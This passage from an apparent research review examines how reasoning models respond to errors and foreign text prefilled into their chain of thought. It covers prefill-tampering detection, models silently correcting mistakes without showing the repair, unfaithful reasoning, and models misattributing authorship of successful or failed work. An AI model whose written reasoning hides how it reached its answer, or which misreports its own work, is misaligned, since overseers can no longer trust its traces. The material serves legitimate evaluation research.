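| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision scenarios, models ignored off-policy sentences at least about twice as often as resampled ones. If they ignore an inserted mistake for the same reason, a high recovery rate may show only that the mistake didn't fit the surrounding reasoning. The model's own sentences from other contexts were ignored at least as often as handwritten ones, so style alone doesn't explain the problem.

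In mathematics, the order is reversed. Models ignored handwritten sentences least and resampled ones most. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than remarks about a strategy do. Most recovery tests use mathematics, so this result weakens the argument as it applies to most of them. However, the result covers only the immediate reaction, and it concerns doubts and pauses rather than wrong calculations.

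### How models react to their own text

There is also evidence that trained models process their own text differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next token while they read different texts. Their measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here *pᵥ* is the probability that the model assigns to token *v*. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

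They had five chat models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 20 prompts, and then had each model read all the answers as if each were its own turn. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Each model was most certain about a different set of answers, so the result can't be explained by one model's answers being easier to predict. G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text across the models they studied.

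The effect depends on size and training. It is essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey followed one model, OLMo-3-32B, through its training stages:

| Stage | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Essentially no |
| After SFT | Only when the text is in the model's turn |
| After DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | In the model's turn, in the user's turn, and without chat formatting |
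| After RL | As after DPO, with a wider gap |

This makes it harder to compare a pretrained model with a later version of itself in a recovery test. The later version may be better at recovering but also more sensitive to text it didn't write.

G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal representation of surprise, which tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own predictions. Changing this representation changed the entropy of the output. They also found that the topic of a trained model's output is often settled before the first token, and that a prefill on a different topic raises the output's entropy.

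An inserted mistake probably makes a trained model less certain than its own text would. This could help recovery by making words such as "Wait" more likely, or harm it by making every later step less reliable. The experiments did not measure recovery, so they don't show which effect is stronger. A mistake the model was likely to make would cause little surprise, which fits the argument that natural errors are harder to notice.

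### A test of prefill awareness

Lower entropy doesn't mean that a model can identify the text as inserted. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues reported in a 2025 forum post that current models seem to rarely detect tampering with their chain of thought. In *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues found that the ability was shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely apparent in normal conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) then tested it in more detail in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*.

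The researchers used preferences because a model might reject a false or harmful passage for its content without suspecting that anyone had inserted it. They asked each model to make 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and worded each question seven ways. They kept only the questions on which the model made the same choice all seven times. Eight models had enough stable preferences, between 346 and 673 each.

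The researchers then inserted text in one of three places:

- **In the reasoning.** The model's turn begins with a passage of reasoning that leans towards one option and stops mid-sentence.
- **In the answer.** The turn begins with about 25 words in favour of an option, again cut off mid-sentence.
- **In an earlier turn.** A complete earlier answer favours an option, and the user then asks for a final choice.

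In the main test, the tested model had written these passages itself when instructed to argue for a given option. Some argued for its usual preference and others against it, so the researchers could see whether a reaction depended on the content. Another model checked that each passage clearly leaned the intended way. The researchers also ran the test on the model's untouched text to count false alarms.

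The researchers measured two reactions. A model counted as resisting if its final choice differed from the one the inserted text favoured. It counted as detecting the insertion if, when asked afterwards about possible tampering, it said that some of the earlier text was not its own. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning.

### Detection and resistance

When the inserted reasoning went against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the time and had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered texts the model flags and the share of untouched texts it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. Opus 4.5 had no false alarms, so a score of 67.6% means it detected about 35% of the alterations. It detected a similar share of altered answers but only 9% of altered earlier turns.

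Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models, insertion points and directions (*r* = 0.08), so a model that detects insertions well does not necessarily resist them well. The next table, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the two occurred together when Opus 4.5 received reasoning against its preference.

| | Resisted | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
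| Detected | 24% | 11% |
| Not detected | 25% | 40% |

In this condition, resistance and detection are somewhat related. The model resisted the insertion in about two-thirds of the cases where it detected it and in fewer than two-fifths of the others. But the question about tampering came after the model's answer, so resisting may have helped it detect the insertion. In one example, Opus 4.5's reasoning favoured saltwater but its answer was freshwater, and it took the contradiction as a sign of tampering.

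Different features of the text cause the two reactions. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the passages without changing the argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 to 22.7 for the three Claude models. For Opus 4.5, it would raise a detection rate of 35% to about 70%. The change of style did not affect Gemini 3 Flash, which instead detected passages more often when they went against its preference.

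Rewording had almost no overall effect on resistance. A passage that went against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model. Resistance also rose as the original preference became more consistent, while detection barely changed.

Recovery resembles resistance more than detection, because in both cases the model's final answer departs from what the inserted text suggests. If models respond to inserted mistakes as they do to unwanted preferences, an error's content should matter much more than its style, and recovery tests would mostly measure reactions to the error rather than to foreign text. But the comparison is limited, because a preference is neither right nor wrong, and choosing indie games takes much less work than repairing a calculation.

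A second set of questions, on ethics and AI alignment, gives another reason to treat resistance and detection separately. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its balanced detection accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. When it objected, it almost never wrote that the text came from someone else. It criticized the question or described the passage as its own mistake, for instance by writing that it had been overthinking. A model can therefore reject an inserted passage the same way it would correct its own error.

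### What models use as clues

Opus 4.5 cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging its reasoning as altered, mostly the visible tag that marked the start of the reasoning. The researchers used the tag because they couldn't write into the real reasoning trace and had to imitate one in the visible answer. At least some of the untouched controls contained the same tag, but the model flagged none of the controls, so the tag alone is unlikely to explain why it flagged the altered reasoning.

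Detection also depends heavily on how the researchers ask. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it detected 95% of the altered reasoning. It detected less than in the standard test when the question didn't mention a prefill attack. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection and resistance, but the model also became more likely to abandon its own unaltered earlier answers.

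In longer records of agents' work, models relied on clues that had little to do with who wrote the text. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software task as their own if it had succeeded. In one set of conversations, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results considerably.

The preference for successful work makes it harder to distinguish reactions to foreign text from reactions to mistakes. If a model tends to disown failed work, it may react to its own error as if someone else had made it.

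### What models do when nobody asks

In a recovery test, nobody asks the model whether the text is its own. To see how models behave without that question, Wang and colleagues took existing conversations, replaced one assistant turn in most of them, and gave the full set to 14 models. In one task, a model rated how likely it was that a turn came from a different source. In another, it continued the conversation.

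Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for guessing. But when the models were continuing the conversation, each mentioned tampering in less than 1% of cases.

In one example, the researchers put a passage about the software LangChain into a conversation about a Holocaust denier. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 was certain that the passage didn't belong. When told to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the passage. In a conversation about local crime statistics, it recognised a formal, list-like turn as foreign when asked, but adopted its formal style when told to continue.

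G. and Lindsey found a similar separation inside models. The mechanism that lets a model report a prefill is different from the one behind the change in entropy, and it becomes active only just before the model has to judge the text. An insertion may therefore affect a model even when the model doesn't report it.

### How far the results apply to reasoning models

Many of the models in recovery tests have open weights. The three open-weight models in the preference test (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never detected insertions in their normal style. They did somewhat better with absurd styles. Gemma detected 96% of passages in a cute internet dialect but only 1% of passages in capital letters, and the other two detected less than 8% in any of these styles.

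None of the three is a reasoning model, so the results don't show whether QwQ-32B or the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 can detect an inserted step.

The evidence on closed models is also dated, since Opus 4.6 is the newest Claude model in these experiments. Because it rejects prefills, the researchers could test it only by replacing earlier turns or giving it finished records. A high detection rate also needs a control, because on software tasks Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of the work it was shown, including most of its own successful work.

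### Reasons to keep inserting errors

Inserted errors allow comparisons that natural errors don't. Tsui, for example, could give 14 models the same mistake in two places. With natural errors, each model makes different mistakes on different problems, and a strong model may make too few to study. Even if the absolute recovery rates are wrong, a comparison can be informative as long as the inserted text is equally unusual in both conditions. That is easier to ensure when comparing one model in two conditions than when comparing two models, since a sentence may be likely for one model and unlikely for another.

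Agents routinely read foreign text such as tool outputs, so developers want to know how agents react to it. A realistic test would label the inserted text as a tool's output instead of presenting it as the model's own reasoning.

Foreign text is also not harmful in general, as Li and Goyal's test with correct guidance on easy questions showed.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that inserted errors are too easy to notice. Models may recover often after a wrong step because they are robust, or because they are good at spotting implausible steps. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing recovery from both likely and unlikely errors on the same problems.

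### Making the errors more natural

The most direct remedy is to use errors from the model's own attempts. The experimenter samples many solutions to a problem, finds one with a mistake, cuts the trace just after the mistake and lets the model continue. Both the mistake and the reasoning before it are then on-policy.

The experimenter should choose these traces because they contain a mistake, whether or not they ended correctly, since choosing failed attempts makes recovery look worse than it is. A test of natural recovery should therefore keep traces like those that Chen, Yu and colleagues removed, which contained a serious error but ended correctly. The search for mistakes is also biased, because a judge may overlook the same subtle errors that models miss.

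Resampling can provide errors at a chosen point. The experimenter samples the next step repeatedly and keeps the wrong versions, much as Macar and colleagues kept sentences with a particular meaning. This is practical for a short step if the model makes a mistake there 1% of the time, since getting one takes about 100 samples on average, but it is hardly practical if the rate is one in 100,000.

Matching the model's style takes less effort. Wang and colleagues gave each model five of its own normal responses to imitate when writing the passages to insert. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for answers, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Resistance also fell, but by less.

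However, a mistake written in the model's style can still be implausible. In one experiment, Macar and colleagues had an agent use the tested model's token probabilities to compose sentences for insertion. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, perhaps because even the most likely sentence the agent found was not one the model would have written there.

Anyone with a model's weights can also compute how probable each inserted error was and report recovery rates separately for likely and unlikely errors. If the rates are similar, the argument about conspicuous errors is much weaker. The calculation takes little compute but is imperfect, because a model can phrase the same mistake in many ways and the probability of one sentence covers only one phrasing.

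If the experimenter measures both the baseline rate *B* and recovery after a harmless insertion by the same writer, the total drop splits into two parts:

$$B - R_{\text{wrong}} = (B - R_{\text{correct}}) + (R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{wrong}})$$

Part of the loss in performance comes from inserting any text at all, and the rest comes from the mistake itself. Von Recum and colleagues' figures cover only the loss from the mistake. Experimenters should also check the exact text the model receives, since a missing space or a stray tag where two passages join can reveal the insertion.

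A harmless control, which inserts a correct step, can show whether foreign text disturbs the model. The correct step may be as foreign in style as a wrong one, but it contains no implausible claim for the model to detect. Tests of how well a model detects its own errors therefore need to use errors it was likely to make.

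## Why similar tests give very different recovery rates

On mathematics problems, von Recum and colleagues found that models nearly always recover from a wrong step, while Li and Goyal found that they recover from a distraction only 75% of the time on average. Both studies interrupt open-weight reasoning models during a correct trace and use the same sampling settings for the continuations. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers inserted and where.

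### Five models in both studies

The table shows how often the five models tested in both studies reached the right answer in mathematics. The first three columns come from von Recum and colleagues and average over insertion points from 10% to 90% of the trace. The last two come from Li and Goyal, whose inserted passage is a fifth as long as a full trace.

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Unrelated sentence | Unrelated passage, at 20–80% | Unrelated passage, at the start |
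|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 90.7% | 87.6% | 84.7% | 64.8% | 44.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 98.2% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 79.8% | 48.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 96.9% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 85.4% | 65.5% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 99.2% | 98.8% | 97.7% | 82.0% | 21.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 98.9% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 53.0% |
| **Average** | **96.8%** | **95.9%** | **93.4%** | **79.7%** | **46.4%** |

These models have an average recovery rate of 73.0% across all five of Li and Goyal's insertion points, 23 points below their average after a wrong step. Less than 3 of those points come from replacing the wrong step with an unrelated sentence, almost 14 from replacing that sentence with a long passage, and almost 7 from including insertions at the very start of the trace. This breakdown is rough because the studies used different problems.

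Li and Goyal's long passages differ from von Recum and colleagues' unrelated sentences in subject and lead-in as well as length. Von Recum and colleagues drew their topics from a list of 100 that had nothing to do with mathematics, such as quantum entanglement. Li and Goyal used reasoning about another question, apparently from the same benchmarks, so their passages look like the kind of work the task requires. Their passages also follow the linking phrase "Wait. Let me think", which von Recum and colleagues' unrelated sentences lack.

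Passage length seems to matter mainly for some of the smaller models. When Li and Goyal doubled the passage from one-fifth to two-fifths of a trace, recovery fell by about 14 points for R1-Qwen-1.5B and 10 points for R1-Qwen-7B, but hardly changed for R1-Qwen-32B and R1-Llama-8B. Nobody has varied the length from one sentence up while keeping the topic and linking phrase fixed, so the 14-point drop can't be broken down further.

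The choice of problems can't explain why Li and Goyal's rates are lower. Their eight-out-of-eight filter was stricter than the one von Recum and colleagues used and, all else equal, should have made recovery easier.

### How scoring changes the result

Besides majority robustness, which requires five correct continuations out of eight, von Recum and colleagues report a stricter score, which requires all eight, and a looser one, which requires only one. If every continuation succeeds independently with probability *p*, the majority score is

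$$P(\text{majority}) = \sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k}$$

The probability that all eight succeed is *p*⁸, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. The same model can therefore look almost perfect or very unreliable:

| Recovery rate per continuation | At least one of eight | Majority of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 59.4% | 1.7% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94.4% | 16.8% |
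| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 66.3% |

These figures assume that the model is equally likely to fail on every problem. If it instead always recovered on 80% of the problems and never on the rest, all three scores would be 80%. The scores differ most when failures are spread over many problems, so reporting all three shows how concentrated the failures are.

Li and Goyal's average of 75% would rise to 89% under majority scoring if recovery were equally likely on every question, which is more than half of the way to 100%. However, scoring doesn't affect the comparison of the five shared models, because both sets of figures appear to count single continuations. Von Recum and colleagues' averages suggest this because several are 98.9%, and a share of 600 problems can round to 98.8% or 99.0% but not 98.9%.

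Li and Goyal's results at each insertion point are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with one continuation for each of 200 questions. If so, the margin of error is about 7 points for a rate near 50% and 4 points for a rate near 90%, and small differences between models or insertion points may be due to chance.

### Problems that a model solved once

Li and Goyal chose a second set of questions separately for each model, giving extra weight to questions the model often failed. Average recovery in mathematics was 53.8% on this set, compared with 74.9% on the main set. The models and the type of distraction were the same, so the choice of questions alone lowered recovery by 21 percentage points.

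Much of this difference has nothing to do with the distraction, because a model will fail some of these questions on a new attempt even if nobody interferes. Let *p* be a model's chance of solving a given problem, which varies from problem to problem. If researchers keep only the problems that the model solved in *k* out of *k* attempts, its expected success rate on a new attempt is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{solved } k \text{ of } k\,] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^{k+1}]}{\mathbb{E}[p^{k}]}$$

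Suppose a model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If a test keeps only the problems the model solves on one attempt, three-quarters of the remaining problems are easy ones, and the model solves 75% of the remaining set on a new attempt. If it then recovers from an inserted mistake 70% of the time, the mistake has lowered its accuracy by 5 points, but a comparison with an assumed baseline of 100% would show a drop of 30 points. Keeping only the problems the model solves on all eight of eight attempts removes nearly all the hard ones and raises the true baseline to 90%.

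The success rate on new attempts isn't the right baseline either, because the interrupted traces come from successful attempts. On questions that a model had solved only once in eight attempts (12.5%), the 15 models recovered from the distraction 32% of the time on average. On questions they had solved four times in eight (50%), they recovered 45% of the time. These figures don't show that the distraction helped in the first case or did almost no harm in the second.

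Measuring the baseline from the untouched prefix solves both problems, but neither study reports this rate. The closest substitute is von Recum and colleagues' test with a correct step. R1-Qwen-1.5B still fails 9% of the time after that step, so a control is necessary to tell which failures the injected error caused.

Two sets of questions can differ in difficulty even if a model always solves the questions in both. In the second set, the models recovered on 66% of the questions they had solved eight times out of eight, compared with 75% in the main set. A question that all 15 models always solve is probably easier than one that a particular model always solves.

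### The start of the trace

The next table shows Li and Goyal's results at each insertion point, averaged over all 15 models. The second row is from a follow-up experiment in which they kept the first paragraph of the model's original trace.

| | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 55.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 74.9% |
| First paragraph kept | 84.5% | 87.4% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 78.7% | 86.2% |

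A distraction at the very start does by far the most damage, and after the 20% point its position makes little difference. This surprised Li and Goyal, because models usually do little real work in their opening lines beyond restating the question. Li and Goyal suggest that this restatement anchors the later reasoning by giving the model something to return to.

The design makes this explanation plausible. The inserted passage is the beginning of another trace, so it probably opens by restating a different question, and at the 0% point the trace contains no other restatement. Von Recum and colleagues never intervened before the 10% point, by which time a model has normally restated the right question.

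Keeping the first paragraph raised recovery from insertions at the start from 21.0% to 74.5% for R1-Qwen-32B and from 32.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3-32B. With that paragraph kept, 12 of the 15 models recovered at least 83.5% of the time, averaged over all insertion points. Of the other three, LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B improved by more than 20 points but stayed below 60%, and QwQ-32B stayed at about 79%. Li and Goyal mention only the first two as exceptions in their text, but the QwQ-32B result is in their detailed results.

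However, some of the changes are hard to explain. A trace cut at 20% or later should already contain its first paragraph, so keeping that paragraph should make no difference. But recovery rose by 11 points at 20%, and at 80% it fell by 29.5 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the two experiments apparently differed in some other way. The 29-point average gain at the start is much larger than the average changes elsewhere, so the first paragraph probably does help, but perhaps by less than the table suggests. A control with a first paragraph that doesn't restate the question would separate the effect of the restatement from the benefit of having any on-topic text.

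The insertion point also affects whether small or large models recover more often. Among the distilled Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter model recovers least often from a distraction at the start (21.0%, compared with 44.0% and 48.5% for the two smaller models) but most often at the later points. Its overall average is lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's only because of its low recovery rate at the start. In the Qwen3 family, however, the smaller models do better at the later points too.

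### Different errors and model sizes

The distraction tests do not show how much the type of mistake matters. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared five types of change to partial solutions of school mathematics problems. They gave 13 models the correct and altered versions and measured the difference in accuracy. The correct version serves as a baseline, which many other studies lack.

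In the first type, a program replaced an equation's result with a false one, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The second type changed the units, such as by writing 160 minutes as 9,600 seconds. The third added a claim that the problem's author believes a false equation, but left the correct equation in place. Of the other two types, one removed steps and asked for the answer, and the other added irrelevant remarks to a correct solution. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for nine of the models and the average for all 13.

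| Model | False result | Changed units | Author's false belief | Skipped steps | Extra remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −6 | −2 | −10 | +3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
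| Qwen3-235B | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Average of 13** | **−18.0** | **−8.6** | **−2.8** | **−2.2** | **−0.4** |

False results did the most damage overall, almost all of it in the smaller models and GPT-4o-mini. Many of these errors were crude, so the small models' failures can't all be due to subtle mistakes. For example, one altered solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, which Gemini 3 Flash dismissed as a typo.

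The loss from changed units is less certain. In their summary, Aravindan and Kejriwal put it at 20 to 30% even for the largest models, but none of the large models in their results lost more than 8 points. They also warn that many questions don't specify a unit, so a model that gives a correct duration in seconds may count as wrong because the reference answer is in minutes.

Extra remarks barely lower scores here, while Li and Goyal's irrelevant passages lower them by 25 points. In the published examples, the remarks surround a complete solution that already contains the answer, so the model only has to repeat it. Li and Goyal's passage interrupts unfinished work and starts a different task. Because "irrelevant text" covers both cases, a single recovery rate for it isn't meaningful.

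Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that a tenfold increase in model size reduces the loss from a false result by 17 points. The reduction is only 3 to 4 points for changed units, false beliefs and skipped steps, and practically zero for extra remarks. These estimates are rough because the sizes of five of the 13 models are unknown. The researchers assumed one trillion parameters for some of these five, including GPT-4o-mini, and 1.5 trillion for the others.

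Model size can't be the whole explanation. R1-Qwen-1.5B has half as many parameters as Ministral 3B, but in von Recum and colleagues' study it did only 3.5 points worse after an early wrong step than after an early correct one. It learned in training to write long traces with frequent checks. Some of the inserted steps in that study may also have been harmless, whereas a program that changes the result of an equation always produces an error. The models in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study apparently received the partial solution as something to complete, not as their own reasoning, since some models' corrections include the phrase "the partial solution".

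There is little evidence on how recovery from calculation errors compares with recovery from reasoning errors, though this comparison would be especially useful. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) prefilled one flawed step at the start of Qwen3-4B's solutions to 100 competition problems. The calculation errors included dropped terms and wrong signs, and the reasoning errors included misapplied rules and unjustified conclusions. In one example, the prefill gives each angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees instead of 180(*n* − 2)/*n*. For a heptagon, that is 252 degrees instead of about 129.

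Accuracy fell from 31% without the flawed step to 20% with it. The test set mixes reasoning errors and calculation errors, and the researchers report no separate results for them. They separated the two types only in training. A version of the model trained on reasoning errors scored 23% on the flawed problems, and one trained on calculation errors scored 21%. With 100 problems and a standard error of about 4 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

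The 20% recovery rate is misleading without its baseline. Amjith and colleagues didn't limit the test to problems the model could solve, so most of the failures would have happened anyway. The low baseline also suggests that the model wasn't reasoning at length. Li and Goyal allowed the smaller Qwen3-1.7B up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and it solved 92% of the problems in the collection from which these 100 came.

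### What to report with a recovery rate

For other researchers to compare a recovery rate with their own, a study needs to state:

- the inserted text, including its length, its writer, any linking phrase, and whether someone checked that it contains a real error
- whether the text is in the model's reasoning, its visible answer or the user's message
- the insertion point, and whether the model had already restated the question
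- how the researchers selected the problems, including the number of attempts and which models had to succeed
- the success rate from the untouched prefix and after a correct insertion of similar length and style
- the share of single continuations that were correct, along with any majority score, and the number of continuations per problem
- the token limit, and whether unfinished traces count as failures, since recovery often makes a trace longer

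## Whether a right answer shows that the mistake was noticed

A right answer after an inserted mistake doesn't show whether the model repaired the mistake or ignored it and worked from the question, as the silent recovery in the egg problem illustrated. Researchers who read the continuations to distinguish these cases found that some models almost never repair the mistake in writing, even though they usually answer correctly.

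### Inserted mistakes as a test of faithfulness

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the method for a different purpose in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used it to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model has in effect settled on an answer before it writes its reasoning, changing the reasoning should make little difference to the answer.

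*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* reports two tests of an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The assistant's reasoning was short by current standards, averaging four sentences. In one test, a language model rewrote one of these sentences to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there and chose an answer. In the other, called early answering, the researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. One illustration in the paper changes the value of 1×2×3×4×5 from 120 to 100. The assistant then answers 100, so its answer depends on the written step.

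Lanham and colleagues scored each test by plotting how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the change, and measuring the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it always does. The table shows five of the eight sets.

| Questions | Area, added mistakes | Area, early answering | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
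| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.52 | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |

Lanham and colleagues took a low value as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A recovery study would take the same result as a sign of robustness. The two scores are in fact exact opposites when the original answer is correct. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defines a version of the faithfulness score in which the experimenter replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots:

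$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer changes} \\ 0 & \text{if it stays the same} \end{cases}$$

If researchers applied this rule to inserted mistakes on questions a model had answered correctly, the average of *F* would be 1 − *R*, where *R* is the recovery rate. A model that recovers 95% of the time would be scored as faithful only 5% of the time.

An unchanged answer can be misread as either unfaithful reasoning or recovery. A model that writes "Wait, that should be 120" and then answers 120 has used its reasoning, but it counts as unfaithful because its answer hasn't changed. Calling the unchanged answers on the easy science questions recoveries would be just as misleading. The model scored 96% on those questions without writing any reasoning, so it had little need of the sentence that contained the mistake. But that doesn't fully explain when mistakes change answers, because on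 the logic questions reasoning barely improved accuracy and mistakes still changed many answers.

On seven of the eight sets, removing the reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Larger models also changed their answers less often on addition problems, and answers changed less often when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models are often less faithful, though they had no independent way to observe a model's real reasoning. These results are from 2023, before models learned to write long traces, but an unchanged answer is still hard to interpret.

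### Open and silent recovery

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated the two kinds of recovery by having people read the continuations. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all older models without reasoning training, on four sets of school mathematics problems. For each model and set, they took 300 correct solutions, changed a number in each, and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each changed number would lead to a wrong answer if carried through.

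Three annotators sorted the correct answers into five groups:

- The model says there is an error.
- It redoes the calculation without comment.
- It writes the correct value straight after the wrong one.
- It writes something incoherent and then reaches the correct value.
- It reaches the correct value with no visible repair at all.

Yee and colleagues call the first three groups faithful recoveries and the last two unfaithful. In this report's terms, the last two are silent recoveries and the first three are open, because their text shows a repair even if it never mentions a mistake.

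They then varied the size of the error and how strongly the context suggested there might be one. The table shows the published rates of open and silent recovery, averaged over the four problem sets.

| Condition | GPT-4, open / silent | Claude 3 Opus, open / silent | Llama 3 70B, open / silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number too high by 1 | 55 / 21 | 3 / 61 | 4 / 44 |
| Number too high by 101 | 87 / 10 | 2 / 87 | 16 / 73 |
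| Number off by 1 to 3 | 57 / 20 | 3 / 65 | 4 / 56 |
| The same, with ten characters of earlier text scrambled | 71 / 15 | 1 / 98 | 3 / 65 |
| The same, with an instruction to notice and fix mistakes | 64 / 18 | 15 / 60 | 8 / 50 |

After a large error, GPT-4 reached the right answer 97% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 89%, but GPT-4 nearly always visibly corrected the error and Claude 3 Opus almost never did. All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones, which supports the suspicion that conspicuous errors inflate recovery rates.

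Yee and colleagues conclude that whatever increases one kind of recovery decreases the other. That holds for GPT-4 in most of these comparisons, but in Llama 3 a larger error made both kinds more common. The instruction to fix mistakes had the most consistent effect. In all three models, it made open recoveries more common and silent ones less common, though it changed the total recovery rate by only a few points.

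More surprisingly, Claude 3 Opus recovered silently in 98% of cases with scrambled text. Perhaps the damaged text made the model rely less on the trace and more on the question, though the experiment doesn't test this.

A third experiment, which used only GPT-4, varied the evidence for the correct number. Open recoveries were most common, at 66%, when the model could copy the right value from earlier text. They fell to 57% when the wrong value was a new result, and to 17% when the wrong value appeared twice, as if the model had already relied on it. Silent recoveries varied much less, at 31%, 20% and 25%. This is the study's best evidence that the two kinds of recovery work differently, because a model that detects errors by comparing numbers should do worse as the supporting evidence disappears.

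A model can also correct only part of an error. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered trace gives Samantha $123 instead of $125, and therefore Daisy $173. In the final sum, the model changes Samantha's amount back to $125 without mentioning it but keeps Daisy's $173, and answers $398 instead of $400. A score based only on the final answer would not record this partial correction.

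### Correct answers after a wrong trace

A reasoning model can correct a mistake in its trace or in the answer it writes afterward. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace for each problem, ending in an arithmetic mistake, and four reasoning models continued from it. The researchers then checked whether the trace and the final answer each reached the right result.

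In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for muffins, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening gives 3 + 4 as 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B uses this wrong sum in its trace and concludes that Janet makes $20. After the trace, it writes a short solution with 3 + 4 = 7 and gives the correct answer, $18.

On school mathematics problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong result in the trace but gave a right answer 55 to 77% of the time. They corrected the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected the trace in 42.7% of cases and only the answer in 20.1%. On competition problems from the MATH500 set, it corrected the trace in 81.9% of cases.

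The study calls a correct answer after a wrong trace "hidden self-correction". In the duck problem, however, the correction is visible in the answer, and Yee and colleagues would count it as a faithful recovery. The answer doesn't show whether the model noticed the mistake or just solved an easy problem again. To find out, the researchers varied what the model saw before answering. The table shows how often the model answered the school problems correctly after a wrong trace.

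| Variant | Qwen3-4B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Trace closed straight after the mistake | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Question hidden before the answer | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer starts "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| "Wait" added after the mistake | 3.0% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% |
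| New problems with changed numbers and names | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

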